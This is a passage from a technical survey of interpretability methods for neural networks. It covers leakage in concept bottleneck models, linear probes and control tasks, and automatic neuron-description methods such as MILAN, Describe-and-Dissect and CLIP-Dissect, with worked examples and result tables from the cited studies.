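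*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a simple example of how jointly trained units leak. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail. If the network makes "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, then $f$ can separate the two animals by comparing these probabilities, even though neither concept distinguishes them. A user who corrects "fur" to exactly 1 removes that information and may make the prediction worse.

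Their proposed remedy starts with hard bottlenecks, which pass on only yes or no. They also made the attribute predictor autoregressive, so that it predicts each attribute from the photograph and the attributes already predicted. This allows it to learn, for example, that fur and scales do not occur together. In their results on CUB, an attribute prediction counts as correct only if all 112 attributes are right at once:

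| Model | All attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ has the best species accuracy in the table but almost never gets the whole list right. Corrections quickly made the soft joint models worse but improved the hard ones.

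The autoregressive model's success is hard to interpret because Havasi and colleagues used the voted labels. All photographs of a species therefore share one list of attributes, and getting the whole list right is nearly the same task as naming the species. The two accuracies in the last row are almost equal, as one would expect if the predictor had memorized the 200 lists. Saralajew and colleagues point out more generally that under voted labels even a list of yes-or-no answers can identify the species. Hard units prevent the model from passing extra information through decimal values, but they do not ensure that a "red wing" unit depends on wings.

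Havasi and colleagues added a side-channel of unnamed yes-or-no units to concept bottleneck models to capture information missing from an incomplete list of attributes. When trained with only some of the attributes, these models matched the soft joint model's accuracy and still responded well to corrections. However, their predictions depend partly on units with no assigned meaning.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects to treating all leakage as harmful, since a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. That is reasonable if the aim is a classifier that people can correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular unit responds to.

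### Which part of the bird a unit responds to

Covering the beak would easily reveal the problem with the beak unit in the example above. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They blacked out the part of the bird that an attribute describes, then separately an unrelated part, and recorded how much the attribute's score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. A tail-colour unit's score should change a lot when the tail is covered but hardly at all when the head is.

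On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model predicted the tail's colour just as well with the tail covered, and they think it inferred the colour from the head and body. The difference was larger in everyday photographs where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095). It was largest on simple artificial images where the shape on the left gave no clue to the shape on the right (0.500 against 0.052). The test can therefore detect units that depend on the right region, and the CUB units mostly do not depend on it.

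The researchers could even change the scores of units trained on artificial images by altering parts of the image outside the relevant region. When they searched for the most damaging change, a seven-layer model's scores moved across almost the whole range, although the model was perfectly accurate on ordinary images. Nobody would meet such altered images in practice, so this is a weaker objection than the covered tail. Shallower networks were less vulnerable. Penalising large weights and training on adversarial images did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy. In a separate test on ordinary images, the scores were more consistent when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. This makes sense, because a network can hardly infer the tail from the head if the two vary independently.

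Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each attribute score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the patch's position shows what the unit responded to. With voted labels, the patch lay near the correct part in 80% of cases for head attributes but only 18% for body attributes. The units for bodies, wings and tails were mostly responding to heads, which are the best clue to the species. Training the same model on the workers' original labels changed the figures to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, so the voted labels caused much of the confusion. The figures for tails and legs stayed low even with the original labels, at 8% and 4%.

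Limiting the network to small patches also removed much of the extra information about species from the attribute scores. A linear classifier could recover the species from these scores 72% of the time when the network was given the whole bird and 43% of the time when it was given patches, which is not far from the 37.5% achievable with the workers' labels. Some of the accuracy that makes bottleneck models competitive seems to depend on units whose names do not accurately describe what they respond to.

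### Concept labels from a foundation model

Few collections have attribute labels for every image, so researchers have used large pretrained models to supply them. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated both the choice of concepts and the labelling. They prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out concepts that were too long, too similar to a class name or to one another, or apparently absent from the training images.

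The labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. For each concept, let $p$ be the list of CLIP's scores over the training images and $q$ the list of the unit's activations. Both lists are first rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. Training adjusts the unit to increase

$$\text{sim} = \frac{\bar q^{\,3} \cdot \bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q^{\,3}\rVert \, \lVert \bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

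where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean contributes 27 where an image one standard deviation above contributes 1, so the images that match the concept best dominate the result. The researchers discarded any unit whose similarity was below 0.45 on validation images. A sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, then learned to predict the class.

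The method reached 74.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 76.7% for a standard network. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, it reached 72.0%, compared with 76.1%. The method is label-free in the stricter sense for concepts, because nobody labelled the units or marked the concepts in the images, but it still uses human class labels to train the final layer. It also checks each unit against CLIP's scores, so if CLIP gives high scores for "red wing" to any photograph of a reddish bird, a unit that does the same will pass the filter.

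Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with those supplied with CUB, the celebrity faces of CelebA, and Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects. They gave all models the same list of concepts. The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On CUB, 97% of the attributes that the object detector Grounding DINO marked as present were also present in the reference labels, and it found 90% of the attributes those labels listed as present. On Shapes3D, CLIP, which they rated the best of the three labellers they tried, scored only 32% and 30% on the same two measures. The researchers suspect that artificial images were too unlike the ones the labellers had learned from.

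Inaccurate concept scores often had little effect on the predicted class. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the label-free one. F1 measures how well each model predicts the class, and AUC measures how well its concept scores match the reference labels. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Images | Ordinary: class F1 | Ordinary: concept AUC | Label-free: class F1 | Label-free: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
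| Shapes3D | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| CelebA | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Random guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, so values far below that are hard to take literally, but the ordinary model clearly has better concepts in every case. A bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels came much closer to the ordinary model on CUB, with an AUC of 0.79. Leakage, by Debole and colleagues' measure, was higher in the label-free model than in the ordinary one on Shapes3D (0.64 against 0.18) but lower on CUB (0.01 against 0.10). The CUB reference labels are the voted ones in the usual version of the dataset, so a high score there has the weakness already described.

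The covering test gave a similar result for the label-free model. Raman and colleagues found that hiding the relevant part of a bird changed the model's scores by 0.053, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.052.

Debole and colleagues deliberately chose labellers that need little compute, and current models would probably label more accurately. That would reduce wrong labels, but it wouldn't fix units that predict the right label from the wrong evidence. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) refines machine labels with a small number of human annotations.

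### Probes

A probe applies attribute labels to a network that somebody has already trained. The network's weights stay fixed. If $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ matches the labels. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, so a probe picks out a unit in the broad sense, usually one that mixes many neurons. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features do not consistently beat such simple probes.

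In a bottleneck model, $f$ takes only the attribute units as input. A probe's output goes to the researcher, not to the rest of the network. High probe accuracy therefore shows that a property can be read out of the activations, but the network may not use that property.

Accuracy can even overstate what is in the activations, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random category, which it keeps in all sentences. "Dog" might always be category 17. No language model had a reason to learn this, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised the words. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

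$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at predicting parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

Control tasks can also mislead. A random category depends only on which word it is, and activations usually identify the word, so a probe's success on the control task may come partly from information in the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts a language model scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74.48% on the random version. Its selectivity of 19.8 points made it look like the worst probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. The check remains useful where control accuracy is at chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example,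 real probes were nearly 100% accurate at judging whether a count is odd or even, while control probes scored about 50%.

Selectivity says nothing about use, however. Elazar and colleagues addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing the property and watching what happens to the model's predictions. Removing the direction $w$ from an activation vector means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

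$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

A new probe may then find the same property along another direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. They applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

Recent tests on larger models support the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that reads true or false from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's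 answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features had a large effect on the probe's reading, so a researcher monitoring the probe would have overestimated the effect on the model.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes that differ only in how they were fitted. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights $w$ that minimise the prediction error, while ridge regression minimises the error plus $\lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$, which discourages large weights. On the language model Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe fitted its training data best, but changing activations along its direction had practically no effect on the output. The intervention loss, which measures how far the output remains from the intended one, was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best ridge probe, it was 7.1.

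The results differ because least squares found a direction along which activations hardly vary. Such a direction can separate the examples without being one the model uses. On Llama, testing on held-out data would have raised suspicion, because the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Held-out testing would not have revealed the problem in a smaller test network, where the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe, but intervening with it still had no effect. The researchers chose the strength of the ridge penalty using the intervention results, so they have not shown that accuracy alone is enough to pick the right probe.

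Models do sometimes use the information that a probe can read from them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes found spatial information in two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction worked as intended. In the image-understanding part of BAGEL, intervening along one direction or a set of 16 had no effect specific to spatial information, and the researchers think the information is entangled with the model's general abilities.

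In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed the activations of OLMo language models at one sentence in a short list and asked the models to identify that sentence. A linear probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong.

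## Describing units with a captioning model (MILAN and its successors)

A list of concepts cannot cover everything a unit may respond to, whether engineers use the list before or after training. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals but not on other grass. Network Dissection could at best label it "grass". The paper's method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), produces a free-form phrase instead. It works much like an image captioner, except that its input is a set of image regions that activate one unit.

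### From fifteen images to a phrase

For each unit, MILAN collects the 15 images in a probing dataset that activate the unit most. A mask on each image marks the regions where the unit's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. The captioning model receives only these images and masks.

Existing caption collections were unsuitable for training this describer because each caption covers the whole scene in a single image. Hernandez and colleagues collected their own, MILANNOTATIONS. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks, including image classifiers, image generators and a network trained without labels. They showed each unit's 15 masked images to three online workers, who summarised in one sentence what the highlighted regions contained. Unlike Network Dissection, MILAN therefore depends on people having labelled units, although it needs no new labels to describe units outside the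 collection.

The researchers trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. One is a captioner that estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ after seeing the masked images $E$. The other is a small language model that sees only the text and estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest score

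$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once the images are known. With $\lambda = 0$, it is ordinary captioning. Hernandez and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.2$. They generated 50 likely descriptions with the captioner and ranked them by score.

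Invented probabilities for the grass unit show what the penalty does (the logarithms are natural ones):

| Phrase | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.12 | 0.05 | **−2.12** | −1.52 | 0.88 |
| grass near animals | 0.08 | 0.0002 | −2.53 | **−0.82** | 5.99 |
| grass animal grass | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −4.14 | **6.91** |

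Ordinary captioning picks "animals", which people write for many units. A small penalty on common phrases is enough to give the more specific phrase the highest score. The full penalty favours a garbled phrase because nobody writes it, and Hernandez and colleagues found that this unweighted objective tends to produce clumsy text.

The penalty depends on how often people use a phrase, not on how often the concept appears in images that leave the unit inactive, so it makes descriptions more specific without testing their precision. The scores in the table would be the same even if the unit did not respond to half of all grass near animals.

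### Marking a description against human texts

Three common scores compare a caption with human captions of the same image. CIDEr counts the short word sequences that the captions share and gives more weight to rare ones. SPICE breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, such as "dog", "brown dog" and "dog on grass", and measures the overlap. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to turn each word into a vector, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other caption, so "puppy" gets some credit where a person wrote "dog".

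These comparisons make sense for captions because the people who wrote the reference texts could see the image. The workers who wrote MILANNOTATIONS saw only 15 images that activate each unit, not the unit itself. Suppose the highlighted regions for a grass unit include the legs of grazing cows, and all three workers write "animal legs". A describer that also produces "animal legs" gets a perfect score, while one that produces "grass" gets a very low score.

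Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to compare four methods on classifiers whose units they had left out of the training data. MILAN scored 0.31–0.38, the same captioner without the penalty 0.27–0.34, Network Dissection 0.21–0.25, and the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas 0.01–0.03. Mu and Andreas had found that formulas matched units' activations better than single concepts did, as measured by IoU, so the formulas' low scores here are probably due largely to how little "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" resembles a sentence. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check on MILAN's learned models, not as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable.

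The workers' descriptions of the same unit also differed a great deal. For one unit, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The average BERTScore between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the networks, below MILAN's scores against the workers. MILAN may have scored higher because its descriptions were vaguer. They were shorter than the workers' (2.7 words on average, against 4.5) and used about 1,000 different words, compared with the workers' 4,600.

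Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, tested how far vagueness could go. They sampled 103 units from four layers of ResNet-152, an image classifier, using only units for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They then compared the output of three methods with the human texts, and added a fourth "method" that gave every unit the same label, "depictions". Besides BERTScore, they used two models, CLIP and mpnet, that turn a whole phrase into a vector, and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors. Higher is better on all three measures:

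| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" for every unit | Human descriptions compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | **0.786** | 0.788 |
| mpnet similarity | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | **0.250** | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | **0.854** | 0.848 |

(These BERTScores are on a different scale from those of Hernandez and colleagues.) The constant label has the best average on every measure. Describe-and-Dissect, the researchers' own method, beats it on two of the three measures in the last of the four layers, but no method beats it in the other layers. The ranking of the three real methods also depends on the measure, with Describe-and-Dissect first among them on two measures and last on the third.

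A label that is the same for every unit contains no information about any of them, so a score that ranks it first cannot measure how accurately labels describe units. Bai and colleagues attribute this result to noise in MILANNOTATIONS and conclude that nobody should use it as ground truth for comparing methods. The sample was small and came from one network, but it was the cleaner part of the data, so the full collection is unlikely to be more reliable.

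Comparing a unit's description with a reference text works better when the reference is known to be right. A classifier's output units have such a reference, the class name, but its hidden units do not. On the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, the mpnet similarity to the class name was 0.459 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.279 for MILAN.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues avoid training on descriptions of units by combining three existing models. Their pipeline has these steps:

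1. Run the probing dataset through the network and find the images that activate the unit most. Crop out the most active regions and add the crops to the dataset, so that the top images can include both whole scenes and details.
2. Caption each top image separately with BLIP, an ordinary image captioner. Then have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo simplify the captions and summarise what most of them have in common, which yields five candidate descriptions.
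3. Generate ten new images from each candidate with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and run them through the network. The winning candidate is the one whose images activate the unit strongly and also resemble the original top images.

Nobody has to label units or inputs, so the method is label-free in the stricter sense, although BLIP itself learned from captions. Because BLIP describes images without information about the unit, the summary step has to remove details particular to one image. Without that step, a unit that responded to orange things was described as a "pile of oranges", which fitted one of its images. The researchers acknowledge that turning images into text can lose purely visual properties such as contrast.

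The last step is the most important addition to MILAN because it uses images that were not chosen for activating the unit. It tests precision, since new pictures of swimming sharks should activate the unit if "swimming shark" is right. However, it only compares the five candidates with one another, so a poor description can be chosen if the other four are worse.

### What raters of top images can judge

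To compare the methods, Bai and colleagues showed online workers the ten images that activated a unit most, along with four descriptions. The workers rated each description from 1 to 5 and chose the best. The study covered 800 units of a ResNet-50 trained on objects and 200 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with three workers per unit. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the answers because the worker's choice of best description contradicted their own ratings.

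| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Workers in this position can judge whether a phrase fits ten pictures and reads well, so their ratings reflect only recall, as in other checks on top images. The workers also could not see which part of a picture activated the unit, because the researchers did not highlight it. Bai and colleagues ranked images by the unit's average activation over the image, as their own method does, but they say that ranking by the maximum would probably have been fairer to MILAN. They advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

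The same limitation may hide some of the benefit of generating new images. In a separate test on 200 units, dropping that step reduced the mean rating only from 3.97 to 3.84, but raters who see only top images cannot tell when a description becomes more precise.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, showed workers images from the whole range of a unit's activations. The workers marked which images contained the described concept instead of rating the description, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these marks and the unit's activations. The same accuracy would have cost an estimated $108,000 with randomly chosen images and a simpler way of combining the workers' answers. The researchers reduced this to $720, mainly by choosing 90 images per unit that were likely to affect the result and correcting the formula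 for the uneven sampling.

The study covered 100 units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Describe-and-Dissect, which the researchers ran with a different language model, lost its earlier lead of more than two to one in workers' preferences. Its average correlation was now lower than CLIP-Dissect's, 0.120 against 0.160, though the two were close on ResNet-50 and most of the gap came from the transformer. The best method, at 0.195, picks a concept from a fixed list to fit the unit's whole range of activations. The researchers left MILAN out of the human study because it had come last of eight methods in an automated version of the test. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that descriptions based only on top images are too specific to fit weaker activations.

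Generated images can also test finished descriptions. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, measured how reliably images generated from a description activate the unit. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average rate was 46.1% for MILAN, 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Their own method reached 86.3%, partly because it uses the same kind of test to verify its descriptions and leaves out units without a clear pattern of activation. The test can distinguish between descriptions that seem to fit the top images equally well. For one unit of ResNet-18, these were "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images of the beards activated the unit at a rate of 0.26, and images of the coat at 0.98.

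### Features that the top images share by accident

A unit that responds to spider webs will have many spiders among its top images, and a captioner will naturally mention the spider. As with the dogs on lawns, testing the unit on an image of a web without a spider, or a spider without a web, can show which one it responds to.

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) look for such images automatically. For each top image, they take the most similar image in the probing dataset that activates the unit less than average. They measure similarity with CLIP, which turns each image into a vector called an embedding. For the web unit, the contrastive images show spiders and insects without webs.

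These pairs can help at two points. When a model that handles both images and text proposes descriptions, it can see both sets and look for what only the activating images share. When a method then chooses among candidates, it can subtract what the two images in a pair have in common. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be the embedding of a top image and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its contrastive partner, both of length 1. The adjusted embedding is

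$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. The method adds up the adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the candidate whose text embedding has the largest inner product with the total.

Take a unit that responds to cartons, in a dataset where cats often sit in them. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but suppose there are only two, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A cat in a carton is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its partner, a cat on a rug, is $(0, 1)$. Before the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6, so the unit gets the wrong name. The inner product of the two images is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the adjusted embedding is

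$$(0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.8 \times (0,\ 1) = (0.6,\ 0)$$

"Carton" still scores 0.6, but "cat" now scores 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, "cat" would score 0.4, which is also low enough for "carton" to win.

In a test of the proposals, models wrote three descriptions for each of 200 sparse autoencoder features. On average, 529 of the 600 descriptions were distinct with contrastive images, compared with 390 without them. The descriptions written with contrastive images also correlated better with the features' activations for all but one of the models.

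To test the choice among candidates, the researchers generated images from each chosen description and measured the unit's mean activation on them, as a percentage of its maximum on the probing dataset. They used 200 units from each of two classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. SemanticLens is the method they extended, which uses only top images:

| Network | SemanticLens | With contrastive subtraction ($\gamma = 1$) |
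|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top-k | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | 29.0% | 34.7% |

For the web unit, SemanticLens and other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive version chose "spider web". One of the unit's top images shows a web with no spider, which supports "spider web". The subtraction helped less across the whole range of activations. The contrastive version's average correlation with an image-text model's judgements was 24.2%, compared with 23.3% for SemanticLens and 27.6% for the method that Oikarinen and colleagues found best.

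The subtraction can also remove too much. For a unit that responded to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting what the images shared removed most of the animal features, and the unit's label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With half subtraction ($\gamma = 0.5$), the label was "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where CLIP represented the top and contrastive images almost identically (an average similarity of 0.96). Full subtraction gave a lower correlation there than SemanticLens, 12.2% against 18.3%. Half subtraction gave the best result in that experiment, 25.3%, but only after a language model had added candidates based on both sets of images. Bouanani and colleagues used no human raters in any of these tests. Their method also needs suitable contrastive images, so it cannot separate spiders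 from webs if every spider in the dataset sits in a web.

### Units that respond to something missing

More top images would not help describe a unit that is active because something is absent. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation.

They trained a very small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. All the images also contained 8 to 12 pixels in other colours. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responded to green. The images that activate this output most therefore show red and blue pixels. "Red and blue pixels" would be a correct caption for all of them, but the images with a green pixel contain red and blue pixels too. The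 green pixel that determines the output appears only in the images that activate the output least.

To look for the same effect in ordinary classifiers, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a late layer and pasted a small square from another image into a random corner. The table gives the mean activation afterwards:

| Network | Nothing pasted | Random square | Square from the most activating regions | Square from the least activating regions |
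|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random squares made little difference, so damage to the image cannot explain the large drops in the last column. The researchers also pasted in the concepts that follow "AND NOT" in Mu and Andreas's formulas, but these lowered activations no more than random squares did. "AND NOT" in such a formula means that the unit's active regions do not overlap with the concept, which does not imply that the concept suppresses the unit.

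The suppressing squares had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. These counts do not mean that absence is a major part of what every unit encodes, because a significant effect can be small and the squares were the most suppressive ones in a large collection. But the average drop in ResNet-50 is large, and a description that leaves out suppression is incomplete. In a few hand-picked examples, features of a closely related class suppressed the unit. For instance, features of Leonbergers, a dog breed, suppressed a unit important to recognising Border Collies.

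The absence of a feature can also affect a network's decisions. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained a classifier with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. When they tested it on malignant lesions with patches, it recognised only 17% of them, because it used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of missing patches as well raised the figure to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a classifier trained without the bias.

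Captioning the least activating images too is one way to include absence in a description. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, and tests both descriptions with generated images. In area V4, images generated from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images reached either threshold for only about 10%. In the earlier area V1, words captured suppression less well.

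### Deleting the units that respond to text

An experiment can measure a change in the network's accuracy, which requires no reference texts. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten kinds of object and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the word was random and usually wrong. The network was 58.8% accurate on these images and 69.9% accurate on images without misleading words.

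MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers removed these units one after another, starting with those whose individual removal did the least harm on ordinary validation images. Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was less than one point when they ordered all the units in the same way without using the descriptions, so the descriptions helped identify which units to remove.

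Finding the best number of units to remove requires the misleading images, which an engineer would not normally have. Choosing the number using ordinary validation images led to removing eight units, which raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Even the larger gain from removing the best number of units recovers less than half of the lost accuracy. The experiment also tests the descriptions as a group, so many of the 300 units could have the wrong description without affecting the result.

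Bai and colleagues selected units by their descriptions and removed them from a classifier of satellite images. About 42% of the units in one layer had descriptions related to fishing, and removing them did not change the accuracy for any class. The probing dataset included everyday photographs, so these units may respond to things that satellite images never contain. Removing the 30% described as pink or purple reduced average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies on spurious colours, but they do not report the effect of removing the same number of units from that layer at random.

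## Naming units without labelled images (CLIP-Dissect and LINE)

MILAN depended on people who had described thousands of units, and Network Dissection on people who had outlined objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs nobody to label units or inputs, so it is label-free in the stricter sense. It picks each unit's name from a list, as Network Dissection does, but the list is just the 20,000 most common English words, and the probing dataset can be any collection of pictures. CLIP connects the words to the pictures.

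### Matching activations to words

CLIP scores how well a word fits a picture by the inner product of their embeddings. These scores form a table with one row per picture and one column per word. The table does not depend on the network under study, so it can be reused for every unit. CLIP-Dissect then runs the pictures through the network and records each unit's activation, averaged over the positions in its activation map. It names each unit with the word whose column best matches the unit's activations.

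Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers is the obvious way to measure the match, but it works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng use a score called soft-WPMI instead. It has the same form as the score MILAN uses to rank captions:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 - w_x + w_x\,p(t \mid x)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

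Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives to word $t$ for picture $x$ when choosing one word from the list. The weight $w_x$ is the assumed probability that $x$ is an example of what the unit responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$, penalises words that fit the layer's units well on average, as measured by $p(t)$, whereas MILAN penalises phrases that people often write.

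This example applies the method to the grass unit from the first section, using four photographs and a list of three words. All the numbers are invented, and the weights are lower than the real ones to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Photograph | Activation | Weight $w_x$ | $p$(grass) | $p$(dog) | $p$(outdoors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| football pitch | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| dog on a lawn | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
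| dog on a beach | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| dog on a sofa | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

For "grass", the pitch contributes $1 - 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$ and the dog on the lawn $1 - 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$. Their product is 0.202. The score is the logarithm of this product minus the logarithm of $p(t)$:

| Word | Product | $p(t)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.202 | 0.05 | **1.40** |
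| dog | 0.099 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| outdoors | 0.242 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

"Outdoors" fits the two activating photographs best, but it fits many other units nearly as well, so "grass" gets the higher score. The two photographs with weight 0 each contribute a factor of 1 whatever they show, so a lawn that left the unit inactive would not count against "grass". CLIP-Dissect needs far less human work than MILAN, but both methods produce descriptions that fit the top pictures without testing precision.

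Oikarinen and Weng examined pictures beyond those with the highest activations for some of the most interpretable units. The names usually fit pictures from the top 0.1% of activations, but pictures from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the name.

### Units whose name is known

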